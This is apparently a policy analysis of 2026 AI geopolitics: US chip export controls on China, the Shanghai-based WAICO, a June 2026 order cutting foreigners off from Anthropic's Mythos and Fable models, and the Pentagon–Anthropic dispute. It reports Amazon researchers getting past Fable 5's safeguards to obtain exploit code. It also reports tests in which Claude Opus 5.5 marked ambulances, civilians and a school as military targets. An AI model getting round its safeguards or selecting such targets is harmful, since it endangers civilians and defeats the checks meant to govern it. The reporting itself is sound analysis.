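China's main response has been to replace American chips. Nvidia had 66 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expect its share to fall to about 8 per cent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard system, and rivals that system on some measures. But CloudMatrix costs about $8 million and uses up chips that China is already short of.

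Chinese developers have also learned to use scarce chips more efficiently. According to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the restrictions pushed them towards different kinds of innovation from their American competitors. Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download, which spreads Chinese AI without Chinese companies having to run it on their own limited supply of chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that efficient open models also help within China, because factories can adopt AI with modest hardware and then produce data that developers can use to improve it. Controls on training chips might do little to stop this advantage.

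China can retaliate most strongly through its control of minerals. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after the United States imposed controls on HBM. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. China responded in October by requiring foreign companies to get Chinese licences for products containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths. After trade talks, both governments suspended these measures for a year. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes the American suspension. China's control of minerals had therefore forced the United States to suspend an export control, which China's own chips had not done.

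China used this power sparingly after the rule on rented chips. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But a week later China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes Zhou Mi, a commerce ministry researcher, as saying that China was "having some patience" but had many options. The trade truce is due to expire in January 2027.

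### The organisation founded in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts ten African and twelve Asian members, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* matches those totals and adds Nicaragua. It does not include the United States, Canada, Mexico or any European Union member.

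WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and make the technology "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Nothing China has announced gives WAICO the power to inspect laboratories, set binding rules or punish anyone. The most concrete offer so far is Xi Jinping's promise of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI rules outside the United Nations system, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing and welcomed it.

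Countries can join WAICO without taking China's side. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia helped found WAICO but also want American chips. Four months later, all three were on the American list of countries needing licences. BIS cited the risk of diversion to China, which is plausible for Malaysia at least. Still, the new requirement gives these governments another reason to want an alternative supplier.

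### Whether China is balancing

China's chip programme is balancing in Waltz's sense, because it builds up China's own strength to offset American power. Allen reports that in 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was preparing for what the United States might do later, as Waltz would expect of the weaker side.

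But China would have made some of this effort anyway. Feith traces its drive for self-reliance to its industrial policy and long-standing fear of depending on other countries, and China has tried just as hard to dominate industries where it faced no American threat.

WAICO's members have not agreed to pool chips, money or models, so they do nothing to offset American power, as balancing in the strict sense would require. WAICO better fits what the political scientist Robert Pape, in a 2005 article, called "soft balancing", the use of diplomacy and institutions to obstruct a stronger state. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks objected the same year that the term could cover almost any ordinary disagreement with Washington.

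The pattern of alliances also fits Waltz poorly. He expected states to join the weaker side when they were free to choose, yet most of the countries that make the key parts of an AI chip have joined the United States. Wohlforth's argument from geography explains this better, since Japan, South Korea and India are close to China and have their own reasons to worry about it. But they may not be entirely free to choose, because nobody but the United States could sell them frontier chips in any quantity.

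### Time bought, or self-reliance hastened

Supporters say the controls give the United States and its allies time to make AI safer and prepare their defences. Opponents say the controls have led China to make its own chips and will leave the United States with neither the lead nor any influence. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that China would rather see the controls as "a window period to grow ourselves".

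Allen agrees with the opponents that the controls, beginning with those on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, clearly made Chinese leaders want self-reliance more. But he argues that this does not prove China achieved it sooner. China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without any American controls, and sometimes with American help. Allen also cites a 2024 Bernstein review of China's progress across the chip industry. He reads it as showing that progress depended on how difficult each technology was, not on how tightly the United States had restricted it.

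The H200 episode supports him. If American controls were the main reason for China's chip programme, an offer of good American chips should have weakened it. Instead, Beijing held the chips at the border. Opponents can reply that the offer came too late, because by December 2025 no Chinese official could count on it lasting. That may well be right, but then lifting the controls now would also gain the United States little.

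Production figures so far favour supporters of the controls. Epoch AI expects China's memory supply to grow quickly, cutting Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 73 times as much in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Combined, the 2028 figures would still give Nvidia about 100 times the computing power of a Huawei limited to Chinese memory. If China does much better than this by 2028, the case that the controls hastened its self-reliance will look stronger.

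The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to judge. Chinese developers are only months behind despite having far fewer chips, but this is weak evidence against controls that actually keep chips out, because nearly half of China's computing power bypassed them. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips. The November rule should provide a better test. If it is enforced and chips matter as much as supporters think, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If they do not, copying and efficiency probably matter more.

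Even if export controls slow China's AI development, they make the world safer only if somebody uses the extra time to reduce the risks, which the controls don't require. The best example is Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, which was possible partly because no Chinese company was about to release a model equally good at hacking. American developers have otherwise mostly used their extra chips to go faster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead reduces the danger only if enmity grows proportionally less than the lead. China's restraint in November suggests that the latest controls have not made relations much worse, but the restraint may not outlast the truce.

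### Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and industries that put chips directly into their products account for almost $6 trillion of output worldwide. An invasion or blockade of Taiwan would therefore be a disaster for nearly everyone. Some have hoped that China would hold back partly because it also needs Taiwan's chips.

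Export controls weaken that hope because they remove much of what China has to lose. The commentary *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China becomes independent of Taiwanese factories much sooner than the United States does, the United States will be far more vulnerable to a disruption there. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, similarly argues that a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip production and that China would gain little by capturing the rest, but that China's own chip factories would be more likely to keep running.

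Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, but it depends heavily on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. If those factories were lost, most of the American advantage in new chips would disappear, although the United States would keep the chips it already had. A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence could therefore slow its development by attacking Taiwan, without attacking any American data centres. This would be a particularly dangerous form of Fearon's preventive war, because the attack would also serve an aim that China has had since long before anyone worried about AI.

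A war over Taiwan would still do China serious harm. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the American one. A war would also end the sales of Dutch and Japanese equipment that China's chip industry relies on. There is no public evidence that the controls have changed Beijing's plans for Taiwan. But until this November, Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which gave them a large stake in TSMC's most advanced production. The new rule is meant to end that. The factory TSMC has opened in Arizona will reduce American dependence on Taiwan, but it is far from able to replace the factories on the island.

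## The June 2026 order that cut allies off from two American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from using Anthropic's two most capable models. It lifted the order 18 days later. Supporters of an American-led coalition promise its members better AI than they could build themselves, but the order showed those members that Washington could suddenly cut off their access.

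### Who could use Mythos before the order

Mythos is so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to vetted organisations, which used it to repair their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Foreign diplomats complained that the programme began with only American participants, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). But Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos, and found in April that it was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

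The White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan in the spring to give 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then investigating whether a small group from a private online forum had accessed the model without permission.

On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of them, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Many of the new partners ran power, water, health or communications systems, and Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to pass a security check before using Mythos, so some may not have started using it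 when the order came on 12 June.

The European Union was in a similar position. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access in late May, but the two sides were still arguing over the terms in June, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The EU therefore probably had only an offer, although some accounts say it had access for a few days.

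Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the government could also choose "trusted partners" to receive early access. The allies soon placed their main hope in that provision.

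### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was available only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the government's letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

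On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic kept discussing its foreign partners with the government. The cut-off therefore lasted much longer than 18 days for cyberdefenders in allied countries.

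The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a notice that requires only the company receiving it to get a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the department gave. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

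Both were legally doubtful. The department had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it didn't already have that power. A regulation about China and Russia was also an odd basis for a ban on Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the order within weeks.

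### The disputed reason

An official told Axios' *Scoop* that another company had told the administration it could bypass the models' safeguards. The official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The models had to stay locked down, the official said, until the government had strengthened its own security systems.

The other company was Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

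Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other evidence supports it. While the ban was in force, OpenAI updated its model for cybersecurity work, and the government did not stop the release. The new version scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). One test cannot show that the two models were equally dangerous, and the government may have known things it did not publish. Still, if the concern was hacking ability, it is hard to see why only one of the two companies needed a licence.

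Anthropic was also on bad terms with the administration, because the Pentagon had separately banned it from military work. The order may have been punishment, though there is no public proof that it was. On 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

### What defenders lost, and what the government feared

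A hospital can repair a flaw in its software if it finds the flaw before attackers do. Taking away the hospital's flaw-finding model leaves the flaw in place, while attackers can keep searching with other tools. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, made this argument in an open letter against the ban.

Glasswing partners probably had plenty to do without Mythos 5, since by then the slow part of the work was checking and repairing the flaws they had already found. But many also used Mythos to write the repairs. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good at hacking within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, an 18-day interruption used up 5 to 10 per cent of the defenders' head start. Foreign partners' access was still uncertain in September, and a three-month interruption would use up a quarter to a half.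 Partners who already had the older Mythos Preview may have lost less, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

The government feared that a bypass would give everybody Mythos's hacking skills through Fable 5. It had good reason to take Mythos seriously. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Anthropic says that perfect safeguards are probably impossible and that someone will eventually find a way round all of Fable's at once. The government could reverse a needless shutdown in a few weeks, but nobody could take back what attackers stole if the models stayed available. When Amazon warned officials three days after the release, they did not know how serious the problem was, so a short pause to find out was defensible. The order also led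 Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

A ban based on nationality is much harder to defend. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and a foreign spy could have used an American account. The weakness was in Fable 5, which was open to the public, yet the order also took Mythos 5 from vetted foreign defenders, who already had fewer safeguards to bypass. Suspending Fable 5 for everyone while leaving Mythos 5 with its vetted users would have addressed the reported danger with less harm to allies. The exemption of 26 June did this only for Americans.

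### How the allies reacted

Britain spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban mattered for defence because drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now used the most capable models.

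The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Several delegations talked to Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that the partners might be countries or companies. A country could pass access on to its hospitals and power companies, whereas under a scheme for companies, Washington would decide which firms in other countries got access.

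French President Emmanuel Macron told the Americans that nobody would buy their AI if they might switch it off at any moment, and he expected progress within weeks, according to Japan Today. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis because many institutions had turned out to depend on one provider. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the leaders not to leave the rules to companies like his, saying citizens of the free world should make them, though the American government alone had made that month's rule for its allies.

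Access to AI was still a source of tension when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued beforehand that the alliance could use every AI capability its adversaries had, provided it moved first. Stanciuc expected little official mention of the subject at the summit, although Trump arrived with the power to decide which allies could use the best models for cyberdefence.

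### What became of the trusted-partners scheme

By early December 2026 the G7 had announced no such scheme. The phrase survived, but the United States alone decided whom it covered.

In July, CNBC reported that the government now had to approve the lists of organisations that could use Mythos and OpenAI's equivalent. The White House denied this and said companies took part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In August, the White House finished the rules for testing new models before release but kept them private, which made it hard for allies to try to qualify as trusted partners. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as one (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

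Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Britain's AI Security Institute said the company had told it that nobody outside the United States had access. ENISA received Mythos 5 that month, more than three months after the first offer, by which time it was no longer the latest version. Bloomberg reported that the administration had told Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had judged them secure.

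Britain got that instruction reversed in October, after lobbying by Narayan and a summit with King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute then began testing the latest models, including one of Google's. The deal was a success, but it applied only to Britain and covered safety testing, not the use of the models by British hospitals or power companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan's caution that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

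### Abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984) that a state in an alliance fears both abandonment, in which its ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which its ally drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that supports its ally on everything is less likely to be abandoned but more likely to be drawn into its conflicts, while a state that keeps its distance runs the opposite risk. The state that needs the alliance more usually worries more about abandonment.

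The June order was a mild form of abandonment. The United States withdrew a defensive tool without warning and refused an exception even for Britain, though it did not desert anyone in a war. Snyder's theory predicts that dependent allies would respond by moving closer to Washington, and at first they did. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in the last week of June, while the ban was still in force.

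Allies risk entrapment mainly through export controls. The American AI plan of 2025, which MeriTalk quotes, aims to "induce key allies" to adopt matching restrictions. Dutch and Japanese companies would then lose sales in China, and their governments would risk Chinese retaliation in a contest whose pace Washington sets. An ally that needs American models would find it hard to refuse. No public evidence shows that Washington has threatened to withdraw models to get such controls, but the June order made that threat believable even if no one states it.

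Relying on American troops and weapons gives allies more protection than relying on American AI models. American soldiers stationed in Germany would be among the first casualties of an attack, which ties the United States to the country's defence. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fighter aircraft changes little once a buyer has it, whereas an American company can at any time alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. The article predicts that the United States will give different allies different versions and keep the best for itself. The distribution of Mythos 5 and 5.1 in September already looked like this.

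Access to American models still makes allies safer than having no access, since they cannot build anything as good. But a cut-off does more harm as they come to rely on that access. The June order did limited damage partly because Fable 5 was only three days old and customers could go back to Anthropic's earlier models. If Washington cut off every American model after hospitals and armies had spent years building their systems around them, those hospitals and armies might be worse off than if they had never used the models.

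A second American supplier gives allies only partial protection. The EU used OpenAI's cybersecurity model while it waited for Mythos, so a ban on one company still left it with a model to use. But the US government has authority over both suppliers, and by the end of June it was restricting both.

### Would the allies' own programmes split the coalition?

Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call". Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries that aim for national control over AI, many of which began before June. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance, and he remembers the revelations pushing Europeans to look for alternatives to American technology companies. Their distrust lasted for years, even after the Obama administration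 changed its rules.

Most of the new plans are small compared with the American companies' funding. Britain has a £500 million public fund for its AI developers, and private investors plan to spend another £1 billion on computing infrastructure. Together, these sums are at most about 2 per cent of what either OpenAI or Anthropic has raised. A group of companies including BAE Systems also intends to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model.

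The EU wants seven very large computing centres, or "gigafactories", for about €30 billion. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thinks Europe needs at least €500 billion for AI in total. Most of that money has not been secured, and disputes over the EU's 2028–2034 budget are delaying the gigafactories, according to Arab 48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026).

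The June order helped put AI on the agenda of an EU summit in Dublin on 13 November, but the leaders did not reach agreement. Antena 3's *Politico* reports that governments were still divided over whether to build their own frontier models. Latvia's prime minister said on arrival that there were much more important things to discuss, and the leaders soon turned to Ukraine.

An ally could pay for things other than frontier models. The table compares the main choices. Its judgements are inferences from the events of 2026.

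| What an ally could do | What it protects against | What it does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from two American companies | A dispute between Washington and one of them | An order covering both |
| Build its own data centres | Losing access to foreign ones | American limits on the chips inside them |
| Run Chinese open-weight models | An American cut-off, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy | Weaker hacking defence, hidden flaws, and China ceasing to release new models |
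| Train its own frontier model | Most cut-offs, if it succeeds | Falling behind after spending the money, or losing its chip supply |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Sudden withdrawal in normal times | A president who ignores the guarantee |

Whether such efforts strengthen the coalition depends on which ones the allies choose. Data centres and testing institutes on allied territory would also help the United States by adding capacity and a second opinion on whether a model is safe. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about AI's dangers. After the McMahon Act, the United States resumed full nuclear cooperation with Britain only once Britain had built a hydrogen bomb, which suggests that an ally with abilities of its own gets better treatment. But Britain could afford to repeat the American bomb programme on a smaller scale, and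 no ally has yet shown that it can do the same with frontier AI.

Chinese models are more likely to divide the coalition, because an ally that relies on them has less reason to help keep chips from the Chinese companies that develop them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore is also a founding member of Pax Silica. It can belong to the American coalition and still keep a model that Washington cannot switch off, and the June order gives other members a good reason to do the same.

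The United States could weaken that reason by telling allies in advance what access they will get, when it may be withdrawn and how much notice they will have. Chicago Policy Review proposes such terms in exchange for common security standards and limits on sharing the technology with others. Kerry would also include allied safety institutes in the review of new models. Neither proposal would stop Washington from acting in a real emergency, but a written agreement would at least oblige it to explain why an emergency order had to cover an ally's hospitals. The letter of 12 June contained no such explanation.

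## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months when the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to the company's models in June 2026. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in March the Pentagon responded by excluding it from military work. The case is the best available test of who can limit military AI inside the leading state.

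### A strategy built on speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, treats military AI as a race that the fastest side will win. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. One of seven flagship projects would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from campaign planning to striking individual targets.

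He also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, which would prevent suppliers from forbidding any use the law allowed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, whose terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

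By March 2026 Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Al Jazeera reported that the military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026)).

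### How the talks broke down

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for its three million military and civilian staff, and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

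Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

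### Who should decide what is allowed

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that in one meeting the company had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions. No commander could sensibly depend on such a call during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A president, unlike Amodei, is also elected and can be voted out.

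Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous weapons because it believed Claude could not yet operate them reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, the government can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans, but before AI it lacked the staff to examine it all. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted a model without these limits.

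Both principles are reasonable, and they conflict less than the public statements suggest. A government can refuse to buy a product because of its restrictions, and the company can still insist on them as a condition of sale. Neither principle justifies stopping other companies from trading with Anthropic.

The government's argument is weaker where there is little law to apply. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which a secretary of defense can rewrite. "Any lawful use" therefore leaves the limits on such weapons largely to the department that wants to use them. Anthropic's argument also has a weakness, because a company that sets limits where the law doesn't can drop them whenever it likes, and the public has no say in either decision.

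### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

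In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In her final ruling in August, she found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

The technical evidence mostly supported Anthropic. Michael had warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. But once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. The government dropped its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still claimed that it could not trust the company. In the memo, Michael had counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner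 through the press" as part of the risk, which Lin considered strong evidence of retaliation.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery and might use the same method to block tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Pentagon skipped procedures the law requires before a designation, and that the majority excused this as harmless.

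The difference between "adversary" and "any person" can explain why one designation survived and the other did not, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). This is good evidence that the refusal prompted the punishment, but weaker evidence that the company's public criticism played no part, since Michael had listed that criticism among his reasons.

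The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation at all. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. The majority's reading is so broad that a secretary of defense could apply it to OpenAI or Google, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

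On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, and two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

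For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts. Earlier in the year, it asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Contractors have to act only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Lin's August ruling ended the much wider ban, under which a company that made aircraft parts could not have used Claude even for its payroll.

### The June directive and the exception for Mythos

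While both cases were pending, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, orders agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's AI policies. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), contracts must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system. That requirement is sensible for any weapon, and the evidence in Lin's court suggested that Claude Gov already met it.

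Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* notes that the memorandum forbids "unlawful surveillance activities". This does not address Anthropic's worry, which was about lawful surveillance.

Meanwhile, the government made an exception for Mythos, the Anthropic model it most wanted. In April, weeks after the designation, news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had begun deploying it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". When Lin ruled in August, the government was still discussing sensitive uses of the model with Anthropic, and she could not reconcile this with a genuine fear of sabotage. Michael's memo also described the company itself as untrustworthy, which would be a reason to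 keep its software out of the NSA. A defender of the government could answer that Anthropic's conditions did no harm there because finding software flaws does not involve the two disputed uses, but this does not address the concern about trust.

### What each possible check did

Anthropic could neither see nor stop how the military used Claude, so its terms were only a promise by the military. They still mattered enough for the Pentagon to spend months trying to remove them. The military used Claude in the bombing campaign against Iran even after the talks collapsed, and nothing in the public record shows that this broke the terms.

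Terms are also weak if the model doesn't follow them. On 8 October Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or for firing weapons. The evaluation company Vals then showed several companies' models simulated drone footage and asked them to mark military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses and sometimes marked ambulances and civilians. Given satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, it marked a primary school in 69 per cent of responses, while OpenAI's models never did. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

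These tests used public models, so they don't show how Claude Gov behaves. But they support Anthropic's claim that its models are not reliable enough to choose targets on their own, and they make the hidden restrictions that the appeals court feared seem fairly unlikely.

Other suppliers made Anthropic's refusal much less effective. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By September, the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Claude by the next month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

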